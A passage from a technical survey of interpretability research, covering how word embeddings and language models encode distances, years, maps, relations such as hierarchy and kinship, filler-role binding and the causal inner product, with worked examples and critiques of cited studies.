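| Distance in the world | Gap in years | Squared distance in the embedding | Distance in the embedding |
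|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 160 | 1.73 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 320 | 1.96 | 1.40 |

The embedding preserves the order of the distances, because C always falls as the gap between years grows. Every year keeps its nearest neighbours, and the rank correlation with the true distances is 1. But the ratios change, so true distances in the ratio 1 : 10 : 20 become 1 : 2.2 : 2.3 in the embedding. The years 1700, 1860 and 2020 form a nearly equilateral triangle, although 1860 should be halfway between the other two. As the gap grows, the distance approaches √2, as if the years had orthogonal directions.

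For short gaps, the squared distance between encodings is approximately 2d/σ, so doubling a short gap increases the distance between encodings by only 41 percent, as in the earlier encodings of trees. The encoding compresses long gaps even more.

The exact numbers would be different for real embeddings. The exponential fits the counts badly at a distance of zero, and changing C(0) shifts every squared distance between different words by twice the change, which preserves their order but alters their ratios. The full theory also has to allow for negative eigenvalues in the table of counts, which is why Karkada and colleagues usually could not predict the absolute size of the waves. Levelling off is more general, since it occurs whenever the association between distant words fades to a constant.

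A conjecture by Gurnee and Tegmark leads to the same result. They suspect that a model represents location with a mesh of reference points at several scales, and each place as a mixture of the nearest ones. Neighbouring towns would share reference points, so their representations would be close together. Two towns with no shared reference points would have representations about equally far apart whether the towns were on neighbouring continents or on opposite sides of the world, unless the mesh included a scale coarse enough for those distances to differ.

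### Measuring along the curve

Even when the straight-line distance between encodings levels off, the distance along the curve may still be correct. The theorem by Modell and colleagues, introduced earlier, guarantees that distances along the curve are correct if cosine similarity is a function g of the squared distance d², with continuous second derivatives and a negative slope at zero. These conditions apply only to nearby values, so the guarantee holds even if similarity stops tracking distance further away.

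The researchers' evidence that path lengths match distances varies. In a text-embedding model from OpenAI, path lengths between dates of the year had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between them, even though cosine similarity didn't fit calendar distance for dates far apart. For colours arranged by hue, the evidence was weak. For years in GPT-2, path lengths matched only after the researchers switched to a logarithmic scale. The method is also fragile because it estimates path lengths by linking each point to its nearest neighbours, and a single false link between distant parts of the curve can create a large error.

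The exponential that Karkada and colleagues fitted does not meet the theorem's smoothness condition. Written in terms of the squared distance s = d², it is

g(s) = exp(−√s/σ), with slope g′(s) = −exp(−√s/σ) / (2σ√s)

The slope goes to minus infinity as s approaches zero, while the theorem needs a finite value there. The problem shows up when we measure the length of the curve. Take two points at a distance of 1 with σ = 0.5, and add up straight steps between evenly spaced points along the way:

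| Number of steps | Length of the path in the embedding |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 19.9 |
| 1,000 | 63.2 |

The total length keeps growing as the measuring steps get shorter. The ideal curve has no finite length, so it can't satisfy the theorem.

The two results are easier to reconcile for real embeddings, which have a finite number of dimensions. If we keep only the slowest few waves for a cycle such as the months, each contributes a term cos(kd) = 1 − k²d²/2 + … to the similarity. These terms contain only even powers of d, so the total is a smooth function of d² and the theorem applies. Modell and colleagues usually had to project representations onto a few dimensions before path lengths matched a simple distance. Projection may help by removing the fast waves, although it also removes noise and unrelated features.

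The 0.97 for dates is weaker evidence for the theorem's assumptions than it appears. If similarity depends only on the gap between days, every step from one day to the next has the same length, whatever the shape of C. So the length of a path through consecutive days is proportional to the number of days, even with the exponential. The finding supports equal spacing, but it can't establish that similarity is smooth at small distances.

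The two groups' results on years also conflict over equal spacing. If co-occurrence depended only on the gap between years, consecutive years would be equally far apart throughout the century, but in GPT-2 the 1990s took up several times as much of the curve as the 1900s. The difference could come from the models, since one result is about Wikipedia word embeddings and the other about features that a sparse autoencoder extracted from GPT-2. It could also come from averaging. Karkada and colleagues plotted the average co-occurrence count for all pairs of years with a given gap, which could hide a gradual change from older to more recent years.

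### Simple word embeddings also contain maps

When jacob_drori posted the globe, the commenter gabrielrecc suspected that much simpler models would give something similar, because the names of nearby places tend to occur together. Another commenter, gwern, agreed that people had been extracting this kind of knowledge from word embeddings since the beginning. The argument is that if a method that barely counts as a neural network produces a map, then finding a map in a large language model is no evidence that it has a model of the world.

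Gurnee and Tegmark had anticipated part of this. They said the earlier studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations, whereas their own probes located tens of thousands of places, many of them obscure. They also cited a 2021 study that found only limited geographic knowledge in small language models, which they suspected was due to the models' size. So large language models seem to know much more geography, but the difference is one of degree.

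Karkada and colleagues strengthen gabrielrecc's objection by showing that circles, timelines and readable coordinates follow from a table of word counts, without a transformer. Word embeddings even recovered the circle of months without any information from the months' own counts. This is similar to an ability cited in one reply to the objection, that language models can infer distances between places their training text never mentions together. Filling in missing relations therefore doesn't distinguish a language model from a compressed table of counts either.

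As gwern pointed out, one could conclude that word embeddings contain a small part of a world model, rather than that language models have none. The counts have this structure because people write about places and seasons, and a compressed summary of the counts keeps some of that structure. On this view, the map is real information about the world, even though it comes from word counts.

The right conclusion depends on what "world model" means. Gurnee and Tegmark claimed only that maps and timelines are basic ingredients of a world model, and said they are not themselves a dynamic causal model. If a world model is any internal structure that matches the structure of the world, word embeddings qualify to the extent that their distances are in the right order. If it must also support planning a route or working out what would happen if a bridge closed, neither the word embeddings nor the probes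 on Llama 2 provide evidence of one.

A better test would separate knowledge of geography from word association by using places for which the two imply different distances. Two distant cities may often appear together in text because of trade or migration, while two neighbouring villages may never do so. If a model's distances followed the map in such cases, word association alone would be a poor explanation. The kinks at the world wars are a similar case for time, and there the word embeddings followed the text. Unlike a fixed table of word vectors, Gemma can use context to correct some distortions, as it did with "May".

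## How are relations between things encoded, such as hierarchy, kinship and analogy?

The distance between two cities follows from their coordinates, and each city has its coordinates independently of the other. Many relations don't reduce to positions on a shared scale in this way. For example, Tokyo is the capital of Japan, a dolphin is a mammal, and Amelia is the mother of James. We can call the thing a relation starts from its subject and the thing it leads to its object, so "capital of" leads from Japan to Tokyo. A language model could encode such a relation in at least four ways:

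| Code | How it works | Relations that don't fit exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed offset | Adding the same vector to any subject gives its object | Siblings; cities and their country |
| Linear map | Multiplying any subject by the same matrix, and possibly adding a constant, gives its object | A country and its several languages |
| Distance and direction | Related things are close together in some subspace, and the direction between them gives the type of relation | Siblings; grandparents |
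| Matching arrangement | The differences within one group of things form the same pattern as the differences within another | A single pair with nothing to compare it to |

### Fixed offsets

King − man + woman relies on a fixed offset. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2024) tested offsets on the BATS analogy questions using vectors from newer models. BATS covers inflection (dog, dogs), derivation (life, lifeless), encyclopedic facts (France, Paris) and lexical relations such as synonyms and parts of wholes. The percentages of correct answers were:

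| Source of the vectors | Inflection | Derivation | Encyclopedic | Lexical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-ADA-002 | 76.1 | 67.7 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| PaLM-Gecko-001 | 74.3 | 60.9 | 11.8 | 12.2 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 23.0 | 27.1 | 5.5 | 2.3 |

The vectors contain more information about meaning than these scores measure. Another method, LRCos, trains a classifier to recognise the class of the answer, such as capitals, then picks a member of that class that is similar to the word in the question. It raised PaLM-Gecko's score on encyclopedic relations from 11.8 to 40.4 percent.

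A high analogy score can also be misleading. If all countries are in one part of the space and all capitals in another, the offset from France to Paris is similar to the offset from France to Tokyo. The offsets then reflect the two categories but not which capital belongs to which country. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) therefore checked whether offsets were more consistent for the true pairs than for shuffled ones. They were, but only slightly for encyclopedic and lexical relations. The paper concludes that some embeddings owe their good analogy scores on encyclopedic relations to this clustering.

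Some relations can't be encoded as a fixed offset v in any model. If Emily is James's sibling, then James is also Emily's sibling, so adding v twice must return to the original vector. This means v is zero, and Emily and James have the same vector. Similarly, if Lyon + v and Paris + v both equal France, then Lyon and Paris have the same vector.

### A linear map from subject to object

A matrix can map different cities to the same country, because it can map the differences between the cities' vectors to zero. In 2023 Evan Hernandez and colleagues proposed extracting such a matrix from the model itself. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (Xia and Kalita, 2025) describes the method and tests it on the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS).

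Take a prompt such as "Miles Davis plays the", which a model should continue with "trumpet". Let s be a middle-layer activation at the subject's last token, and let F(s) be the final activation, from which the model predicts the object. F is the result of many nonlinear layers, but close to a particular subject s₁ it is approximately

F(s) ≈ F(s₁) + W(s − s₁) = Ws + b, where b = F(s₁) − Ws₁

W contains the derivatives of F, which measure how much each coordinate of the output changes when each coordinate of s changes slightly. Hernandez and colleagues averaged W and b over several subjects and applied the averages to new subjects.

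This works only if F is nearly affine over the whole range of subjects. Suppose F(s) = s² and we use the subjects 1 and 3. The linear approximations at these points are 2s − 1 and 6s − 9, which average to 4s − 5. For a new subject at 2, this average gives 3 instead of 4, but at 5 it gives 15 instead of 25. Accurate predictions for new subjects are therefore evidence that the computation is close to affine.

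Xia and Kalita built the approximation from eight pairs per relation and tested it on other pairs, keeping those that the language model GPT-J answered correctly. They counted a success when the approximation gave the same most probable next token as the model. The table compares it with a version that leaves out the constant b:

| Approximation | Word forms | Other relations |
|---|---|---|
| With b | 95% | 61% |
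| Without b | 90% | 40% |

W is computed from the model's derivatives rather than fitted to the answers, so despite its size it can't succeed here just by memorising pairs. But the scores are for the best of several subject layers, and Xia and Kalita didn't test whether changing s along the directions W uses would change the model's answer.

Adding a constant vector without multiplying by W failed on word forms, even though analogies for inflection scored well. Analogies compare vectors of the same kind, whereas this method goes from a middle layer to the last one. Two layers can encode the same word differently, so a fixed offset that works within one layer may not work between layers. For the colours of things, addition was more effective than multiplying by W. In tests of Llama-7b in four languages, the full approximation matched the model on 70 percent of colours, addition alone on 45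 percent, and W alone on 19 percent.

The training text also matters. According to Lee and colleagues, Jack Merullo and colleagues (2025) found linear maps in GPT-J and OLMo 7B for relations whose subjects and objects often occur together, such as countries and capitals, but not for rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives. This is a correlation, and frequency may not explain the difference because the relations also differ in other ways. For example, capitals rarely change, while a company's chief executive may differ between older and newer texts.

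### One subject with several objects

A linear map returns one output for each input, so it can't return both Hindi and English as languages of India. Suppose the vectors for "yellow" and "green" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a banana can be either colour. The output with the smallest total squared distance to both is (0.5, 0.5), which represents neither colour.

The map can still lead to the right predictions. If the unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "yellow", (0, 1) for "green" and (−1, −1) for "red", then the activation (5, 5) gives scores of 5, 5 and −10, and yellow and green each get a probability of almost exactly one half. So a single vector can encode a set of possible answers, but comparing it with one target vector, or checking only the most probable token, won't reveal this.

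Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, use a definition that transforms both sides of the relation. A relation is linear if there are matrices L and R such that

Ls + Ro = 0

for related pairs and for no others. In practice, they require Ls + Ro to have a length of at least 1 for every unrelated pair, and they minimise its average squared length over the related pairs. Setting both matrices to zero would otherwise be a perfect solution. They extended BATS to 100 pairs per relation, plus further combinations where a word has several partners. The average errors were:

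| Relations | GloVe | RoBERTa | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Derivation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encyclopedic | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Lexical | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

The error was above 1 in all three models for part-whole relations, where many words have several partners. It was about 0.33 for antonyms such as "dead" and "alive", where fewer words have several partners. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues conclude that word-form relations have near-perfect linear encodings and that many-to-many relations are harder to encode linearly.

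Much of this pattern follows from the definition. Suppose that bananas can be green or yellow and that grass is green. An exact solution would need

L(banana) + R(green) = 0
L(banana) + R(yellow) = 0
L(grass) + R(green) = 0

Adding the last two equations and subtracting the first gives L(grass) + R(yellow) = 0, so grass would also have to be yellow. If grass isn't yellow, L(grass) + R(yellow) must have a length of at least 1. The lengths of L + R for the three true pairs then add up to at least 1, so their average squared length is at least 1/9. No embedding can avoid this error, because the bound depends only on which pairs are on the list.

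The zeros are equally uninformative, because the study evaluated its matrices on the same pairs it used to fit them, and there were too few pairs. GloVe's vectors have 300 dimensions, so each pair has 600 coordinates, but no derivational relation had more than 202 pairs. A one-to-one pairing of unrelated words would generally also give an error of zero, just as the earlier probe could fit shuffled towns. Xia and Kalita's results on new pairs are better evidence that word-form relations are nearly linear.

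### Categories within categories

Hierarchies are easier for a linear map when each thing has only one parent, as when Osaka belongs to Japan and Japan to Eastern Asia. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025), Kiho Park and colleagues used unembedding vectors to give each category a vector, and found that the difference between a category and its parent, such as mammal − animal, was nearly orthogonal to the parent's vector. For example, the vectors might be (1, 0, 0) for "animal", (1, 1, 0) for "mammal" and (1, 0, 1) for "bird". Changing a mammal into a bird would then not change the "animal" coordinate.

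Lee and colleagues report objections by Satvik Golechha and others. One is the familiar point that random vectors are nearly orthogonal too. Another concerns the comparison for nested categories. Suppose we replace the vector for "animal" with a random vector r. Its dot product with the vector for "mammal" is close to zero, so

(mammal − r) · r ≈ −‖r‖²

which can't be close to zero for any r of reasonable length. Real categories will beat this control whenever their own dot product is near zero, so beating it is weak evidence for a hierarchy.

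A harder control would use nested groups of random words. If four words have orthogonal unit vectors, the average of all four is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) and the average of the first two is (½, ½, 0, 0). The difference between these averages is (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), which is exactly orthogonal to the larger group's average even though the words have nothing in common. The geometry of real categories is therefore evidence of a hierarchy only if it differs from the geometry of random nested groups with vectors estimated in the same way.

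Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied the middle layers instead, and included names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth". They used the method of Hernandez and colleagues to build a separate map from child to parent for each domain and each level of the hierarchy. Many children share a parent, so the map has no ordinary inverse. They therefore used an approximate inverse, which turns the parent "Japan" into a single direction for things that are part of Japan.

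To predict a child's parent, they chose the direction with the largest dot product with the child's activation. They also tried to change the parent by subtracting its direction and adding another's, and counted a success if the model then gave the new parent a higher probability than the old one. They tested on branches that they hadn't used to build the maps. For places, they built the maps from Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested on Asia and Africa. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

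| | Places | Research topics | People | Organisations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct parent | 68% | 52% | 89% | 93% | 72% |
| Successful changes | 67% | 35% | 65% | 57% | 57% |

The best results used 150 to 250 dimensions, compared with 3,000 to 5,000 in each model. A map from one domain often identified parents in another, but interventions to change the parent usually failed across domains. Interventions also failed more often in some models than in others. In Qwen3 14B, they succeeded for only 12 percent of organisms, counting only examples that all four models answered correctly.

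Sakata and colleagues conclude that each domain has its own subspace but that these subspaces have similar internal structure. They compared the shapes of the domains using topological data analysis, which doesn't require matching individual points. Distances between hierarchical domains were typically 0.3 to 2.5, compared with about 4.3 between these domains and nouns from ordinary text. But they had passed the hierarchical concepts through the approximate inverse and taken the nouns directly from the model, which may explain part of the difference.

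Reading each level separately also doesn't guarantee a consistent hierarchy, in which a thing belongs to everything its parent belongs to. The maps recover many individual links, but in one example the method correctly placed the dolphin among the cetaceans (whales and dolphins) and then placed it among the fish. In another, it put the Chinese city of Leping in India but also in Eastern Asia.

### Distance and direction in the polar probe

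A model can also work out relations that exist only in its prompt, such as the layout of an imaginary room. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models encode such relations by distance and direction together. Suppose the prompt states that a ball is left of a plane and below a shirt. In a suitable subspace, the ball might be at (0, 0), the plane at (1, 0) and the shirt at (0, 1). Directly related objects are then 1 apart, while the plane and the shirt, which have no direct relation, are √2 apart. The direction (1, 0) means "right of" and (0, 1) means "above".

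The probe is a matrix B that maps activations into the subspace. For two things with activations hᵢ and hⱼ, it computes the difference

δ = B(hᵢ − hⱼ)

The length of δ should show how closely the two are related, and its direction should match a learned vector for the type of relation. Diego-Simón and colleagues trained B and these vectors together to minimise two losses:

1. The structural loss is 1 minus the rank correlation between the lengths of δ and the number of links on the shortest path between the two things. It depends only on order, so two links don't have to be twice as long as one.
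2. The angular loss applies to pairs with a direct relation. It compares the cosine between δ and each relation's vector with the correct value: 1 for the right relation, −1 for the same relation in reverse, and 0 for any other.

The descriptions covered the order of mathematical variables, objects on a grid, people who follow or help one another, family trees and metro maps. Each listed its relations in random order. Related things still tended to appear close together in the text, so the researchers ended every prompt with a list of the names in a fixed order and used the activations from that list.

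On new structures, the rank correlation for Llama3-8B peaked in the middle layers, at about 0.80 for whether things were related and between 0.50 and 0.70 for the type of relation. Probes on an untrained version scored near zero. The training set had only 30 structures per domain, each described in 20 ways. Renaming the things reduced accuracy much more than rewording the relations, so the probe partly depended on the names in its training data. In family trees, even the early layers gave fairly good scores for the type of relation, probably because names like "Amelia" indicate the person's sex.

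The score for type is hard to interpret because a perfect code might not reach 1. Suppose a model arranges five variables on a line in the correct order. Every larger variable is then in exactly the same direction from every smaller one, but the table of correct answers contains a relation only for neighbours. If the score includes all pairs, as the definition suggests, this perfect line gets a rank correlation of 0.63. With six variables it gets 0.58, so the score would fall somewhat as variables are added even if the code stayed perfect.

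But it can't explain the whole decline that Diego-Simón and colleagues found. Both scores fell as they added things to the structure, and for social interactions and metro maps, the score for type fell by more than half when they added just two things. The polar code may work well only for small structures, although the probe could also be failing to find it in larger ones.

To test whether these directions affect answers, the researchers asked the model about one relation and added the relation's vector, mapped back into activation space, to the activation of the correct answer. Adding the vector raised the probability of that answer and subtracting it lowered the probability, with the largest effects in the middle layers. This shows that the directions have some influence, but the experiment didn't include a random vector of the same size or an attempt to steer the model towards a specific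 wrong answer.

### Why family trees don't fit

If each family relation is a fixed step, a family tree soon leads to contradictions. Let m be the step from a person to their mother and f the step to their father. James's mother's father is at James + m + f, and his father's mother is at James + f + m. The order of addition doesn't matter, so his maternal grandfather and paternal grandmother are at the same point. Fixing only the direction of each step and letting its length vary avoids some of these collisions. But the sibling relation still can't have a single direction, because the direction from Emily to James is the opposite of the direction from James to Emily. Diego-Simón and colleagues therefore gave the sibling relation no direction and used it only in the structural loss.

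Linear maps can avoid both problems. The order of multiplication matters for matrices, so "mother's father" and "father's mother" can give different results. A matrix that swaps two coordinates returns the original vector when applied twice, as a relation between two siblings should. But a matrix can't return all of James's siblings if he has several. The metro maps have another problem, since the distance along the lines between two stations can be much longer than the straight-line distance in any flat layout of the network. Diego-Simón and colleagues expect the polar code to hold only locally for families and metros.

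### Matching arrangements in different domains

A model could also connect two domains without having any shared direction for the link. Consider three points in each of two domains:

| | First point | Second point | Third point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain A | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| Domain B | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |

Each move between points in domain A is orthogonal to the matching move in domain B, but the lengths of the moves and the angles between them are the same in both domains. A single rotation takes A to B, so this arrangement would be easy for a linear layer to use. No fixed offset takes A to B, because the offsets between matching points are (0, 0, 0, 0), (−1, 0, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 1, 1).

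The partial match between water words and temperatures in Gemma 2 2B, described earlier, is of this kind, because corresponding moves were nearly orthogonal. Cowley and colleagues also tested three metaphors: arguments as wars, ideas as food and importance as size. In the first, for example, the move from "attack" to "defend" should be arranged like the move from "criticise" to "justify". They built the vectors from texts that used the words literally, so "attack" always meant an armed assault.

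All three metaphors matched better than chance at all four layers tested. The results for water, war and size held in the much larger models OLMo-3.1-32B and Qwen3-32B. The food metaphor was less reliable, passing at two of four layers in OLMo and three of four in Qwen. In Gemma, its result at one layer was no longer significant after the researchers removed the one pair that steered the model poorly.

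Some shared directions remain. In the size metaphor, corresponding moves had an average cosine of 0.23 at layer 10, while 95 percent of shuffled pairings scored below 0.12. The metaphorical senses might also have come from the words themselves. A model's initial vector for the token "attack" is the same in every text, so it may reflect both armed and verbal attacks even if the example sentences mention only soldiers.

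Cowley and colleagues used the method to compare five professions by role. For example, they compared the doctor, patient and clinic with the lawyer, client and law firm. Only two of the ten pairs of professions matched better than chance, though we might expect clear matches. The researchers suggest that the professions are too similar overall for the analogy to stand out, since their vectors had cosines of 0.70 to 0.78 across professions. With only six roles, the test also has limited power to detect a match.

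### Who did what to whom

"The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" contain the same concepts. If a model encodes each sentence as the sum of its concept vectors, the two activations are identical, so no later computation can recover who chased whom from them. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that models instead encode combinations of a filler, such as "dog", and a role, such as "subject".

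Each filler has a vector f and each role a vector r. The code binds them by multiplying every coordinate of f by every coordinate of r, written f ⊗ r, and then adds up the results. Let "dog" and "subject" both be (1, 0) in their own spaces, and let "cat" and "object" both be (0, 1). The products are then four coordinates, for the dog as subject, the dog as object, the cat as subject and the cat as object. Leaving out the verb, which is the same in both sentences, gives:

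| Sentence | Sum of concepts | Sum of filler–role products |
|---|---|---|
| The dog chased the cat | (1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| The cat chased the dog | (1, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |

To recover the subject, we need a vector u whose dot product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with every other role. Multiplying the code by u leaves only the subject's filler:

f₁(r₁ · u) + f₂(r₂ · u) = f₁

This is a linear operation, so a linear probe can do it. Such a vector exists for every role as long as the role vectors are linearly independent. In the onion code in small recurrent networks, the roles are the numbers 1, 0.1 and 0.01, which aren't linearly independent, so a linear probe couldn't read the second token.

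The binding code also explains why offsets can work for whole sentences. Replacing "actor" with "chef" as the subject always adds (f(chef) − f(actor)) ⊗ r(subject), whatever the rest of the sentence is. Zhang and McCoy tested this on sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. In the embedding model ModernBERT, offsets for the same change of subject had an average cosine similarity of 0.89. A fitted filler–role code explained over 90 percent of the variance in three embedding models and over 60 percent in three language models. They also used the code to predict activations after a change of subject. In all three language models, inserting the predicted activations had almost the same effect as inserting real ones.

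These fits don't establish that the models combine separate fillers and roles. In the experiments with predicted activations, fillers had 128 dimensions and roles had 4, which gives 512 products. The sentences contain only 159 word–role combinations (77 subjects, 77 objects and five verbs). The fitted linear layer that follows the products could therefore give each combination its own direction, with "actor as subject" unrelated to "actor as object". In another experiment, the code also worked for combinations that Zhang and McCoy had left out when fitting it. This is stronger evidence, because a list of unrelated directions couldn't predict the combinations left out.

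Zhang and McCoy present binding as an alternative to the linear representation hypothesis, which they define as the claim that representations are plain sums of concepts. But a filler–role code is still a sum of directions if we count "dog as subject" as a feature. The strong form can therefore still hold, as it did when the Othello labels changed from black and white to mine and yours. Binding adds a claim about how those directions are related, which the strong form does not specify.

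Binding could also produce matching arrangements like those Cowley and colleagues found. If two roles have orthogonal vectors of equal length, changing "actor" to "chef" in one role shifts the representation in a direction orthogonal to the same change in the other. But the angles between different changes are the same in both roles, because they depend only on the fillers. The vectors for hot water and hot metal might each bind a shared code for temperature to a different role. Cowley and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Their match is also only partial, so the two domains would have to differ in other ways.

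## When does a linear encoding preserve causal relations?

Rain makes streets wet, but hosing down a street doesn't make it rain. A language model could have one direction for rain and another for wet streets without encoding this asymmetry. The rain direction could still strongly affect what the model writes, even if nothing in the activations distinguishes the causes of rain from its effects. This section is about causes in the world. Much of the work on linear representations that uses the word "causal" is instead about effects on the model's output. The best-known example is the causal inner product.

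### Concepts that can vary freely

The causal inner product comes from Park and colleagues, who also distinguished the three senses of "linear" described earlier. They treat a concept as a hidden variable that depends on the context and influences the next word. A counterfactual pair is two possible next words that differ only in the value of one concept, such as "king" and "queen". Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. Sex and language are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Changing English to French and changing English to Russian are not separable, because a word can't be changed into both languages at once.

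The difference vectors of a concept's counterfactual pairs give the direction for reading it, γ(W). Park and colleagues prove that the direction for steering it, λ(W), must satisfy

λ(W) · γ(W) > 0 and λ(W) · γ(Z) = 0

for every concept Z that is separable from W. Adding λ(W) to the final activation then makes one value of W more likely without changing the odds for Z.

For example, suppose the unembedding vectors are (0, 0) for "king", (2, 0) for "queen", (2, 2) for "roi" and (4, 2) for "reine". The step from male to female is (2, 0) and the step from English to French is (2, 2), so the two reading directions are only 45 degrees apart. The table shows how much different additions to the activation change the log-odds:

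| Added vector | "queen" over "king" | "roi" over "king" |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), reading direction for sex | +2 | +2 |
| (1, −1), steering direction for sex | +2 | 0 |
| (0, 1), steering direction for language | 0 | +2 |

Steering with the reading direction for sex also makes the model more likely to write in French.

A causal inner product is a way of measuring angles that makes the reading directions of separable concepts orthogonal. It replaces the ordinary dot product γ(W) · γ(Z) with γ(W) · Mγ(Z), where M is a fixed matrix. If this product is zero for every separable pair, then Mγ(W) meets both conditions for the steering direction, so multiplying by M converts reading directions into steering directions. The proof assumes that each concept has enough separable partners to span the space, which means 4,095 partners in LLaMA-2, which has 4,096 dimensions.

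Nobody has a list of that many concepts, so Park and colleagues estimate M from the vocabulary. They assume that if we pick a word at random from the vocabulary, knowing that it is French does little to help us guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. Based on this assumption, they compute the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which describes how their coordinates vary together, and use its inverse as M. In the four-word example, this inverse turns (a, b) into (a − b, 2b − a), so it turns (2, 0) into (2, −2) and (2, 2) into (0, 2), the steering directions in the table. Taking inner products with this matrix is equivalent to whitening the vectors (transforming them so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance) and then taking ordinary dot products.

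The estimate depends on a balanced vocabulary. If we remove "reine", every French word left in this tiny vocabulary is male, and the same method puts the directions for sex and language 60 degrees apart instead of 90. Even with a balanced vocabulary, the assumption leaves one free number for each dimension. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing these numbers, and they use the simplest ones.

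### Tests on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, using 4 to 63 word pairs for each. They left out one pair at a time and compared its difference vector with the average of the others. For 26 concepts, the left-out pairs aligned with that average much better than random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats".

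Under the estimated inner product, most concepts were nearly orthogonal. The ten concepts about verb forms and the four about languages were exceptions. Capitalisation was also related to most of the language concepts, which makes some sense because German capitalises all nouns.

The direction from French to Spanish, computed only from word pairs, distinguished contexts taken from French and Spanish Wikipedia, while the direction for sex did not. In 15 contexts that the model would continue with "king", adding the steering direction for sex raised the odds of "queen" over "king" but hardly changed the odds of "King" over "king". Adding enough of this direction made "queen" the most likely next word after "Long live the", but made "woman" the most likely after "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a".

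Most separable concepts in LLaMA-2 were already nearly orthogonal under the ordinary dot product, which surprised the researchers. In Gemma-2B, the dot product did not capture the concepts' meanings, but the causal inner product did. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) also found whitening useful, since sparse autoencoders trained on unwhitened unembedding vectors did not learn meaningful features.

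### Whitening also separates random words

The near-orthogonality is weaker evidence than it looks. Golechha and others argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that whitening makes almost everything nearly orthogonal. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all the tokens' vectors exactly orthogonal, whatever the words meant. LLaMA-2 has 32,000 tokens and only 4,096 dimensions, so its vectors can't all be exactly orthogonal, but even random directions in that many dimensions are nearly orthogonal.

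They tested this using the methods from the later work on hierarchies, with made-up categories of random words, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". These categories showed the same orthogonality as real ones, and so did real categories in an untrained unembedding matrix. Words for joy were also roughly orthogonal to the direction for sadness, although we might expect them to point the opposite way. One reply is that a context can make words for joy and sadness more likely at the same time, so the two don't have to be opposites. But this doesn't explain the results for random words.

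Some pairs of concepts can be non-orthogonal just because they share words. Suppose whitening turns all the word vectors into mutually orthogonal vectors of length 1. The vectors "accepts" − "accept" and "accepted" − "accept" then have a cosine of 0.5, because both subtract the same word. Similarly, English-to-French and French-to-German differences have a cosine of −0.5 if they use the same French word, while English-to-French and German-to-Spanish differences are orthogonal. Park and colleagues observed this pattern among the language concepts and counted it in favour of the causal inner product. A better control would use random words arranged into pairs with the same overlaps.

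They also checked that the steering directions of separable concepts give uncorrelated readings across the vocabulary. With C for the covariance matrix and λ(W) = C⁻¹γ(W), the covariance of two readings is

λ(W) · Cλ(Z) = γ(W) · C⁻¹γ(Z)

The right-hand side is the causal inner product itself, so this check cannot add independent evidence. The test that left out one pair at a time is more convincing because, with random word vectors, the left-out pair's difference would not be expected to align with the average difference of the other pairs.

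Inferring separability from geometry has the same problem. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) treats near-zero causal inner products as a sign that concepts are approximately separable across languages, but a value near zero is weak evidence of this without a comparison with random concepts.

### Separability is not a causal graph of the world

Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely whatever the value of the other, even if one causes the other. Rain makes streets wet, but a covered street can stay dry in the rain, and a burst pipe can flood a street on a sunny day. All four combinations of rain and wetness are possible, so the two concepts are separable and should be orthogonal under the causal inner product. Changing English to French and changing English to Russian are not separable, although neither causes the other. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis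 for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes separable concepts as ones that do not interfere logically, which fits the definition better than the word "causal" does.

An inner product is symmetric, so it cannot represent the direction of causation by itself. The angle between rain and wetness is the same in either order. The definition also requires pairs of single words, and *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that some concepts, such as truthfulness, have no such pairs. One pair can correspond to several concepts, as with "king" and "queen", which differ in sex but are also different playing cards.

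### Rain and wet streets

Even if we recover rain and wetness perfectly, the data may not determine which causes the other. Let r be rainfall and w the wetness of the street, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. Suppose that

r = u₁
w = 0.8u₁ + 0.6u₂

where u₁ and u₂ are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. Here u₂ stands for everything else that affects the street, such as burst pipes. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) calls a model of this kind a linear-Gaussian structural causal model, because each variable is a linear combination of its direct causes plus independent Gaussian noise.

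Now reverse the arrow, so that wetness causes rain:

w = v₁
r = 0.8v₁ + 0.6v₂

In both models, each variable has variance 1 and the correlation between them is 0.8. The means, variances and correlation determine a Gaussian distribution, so no amount of passive observation can distinguish the two models.

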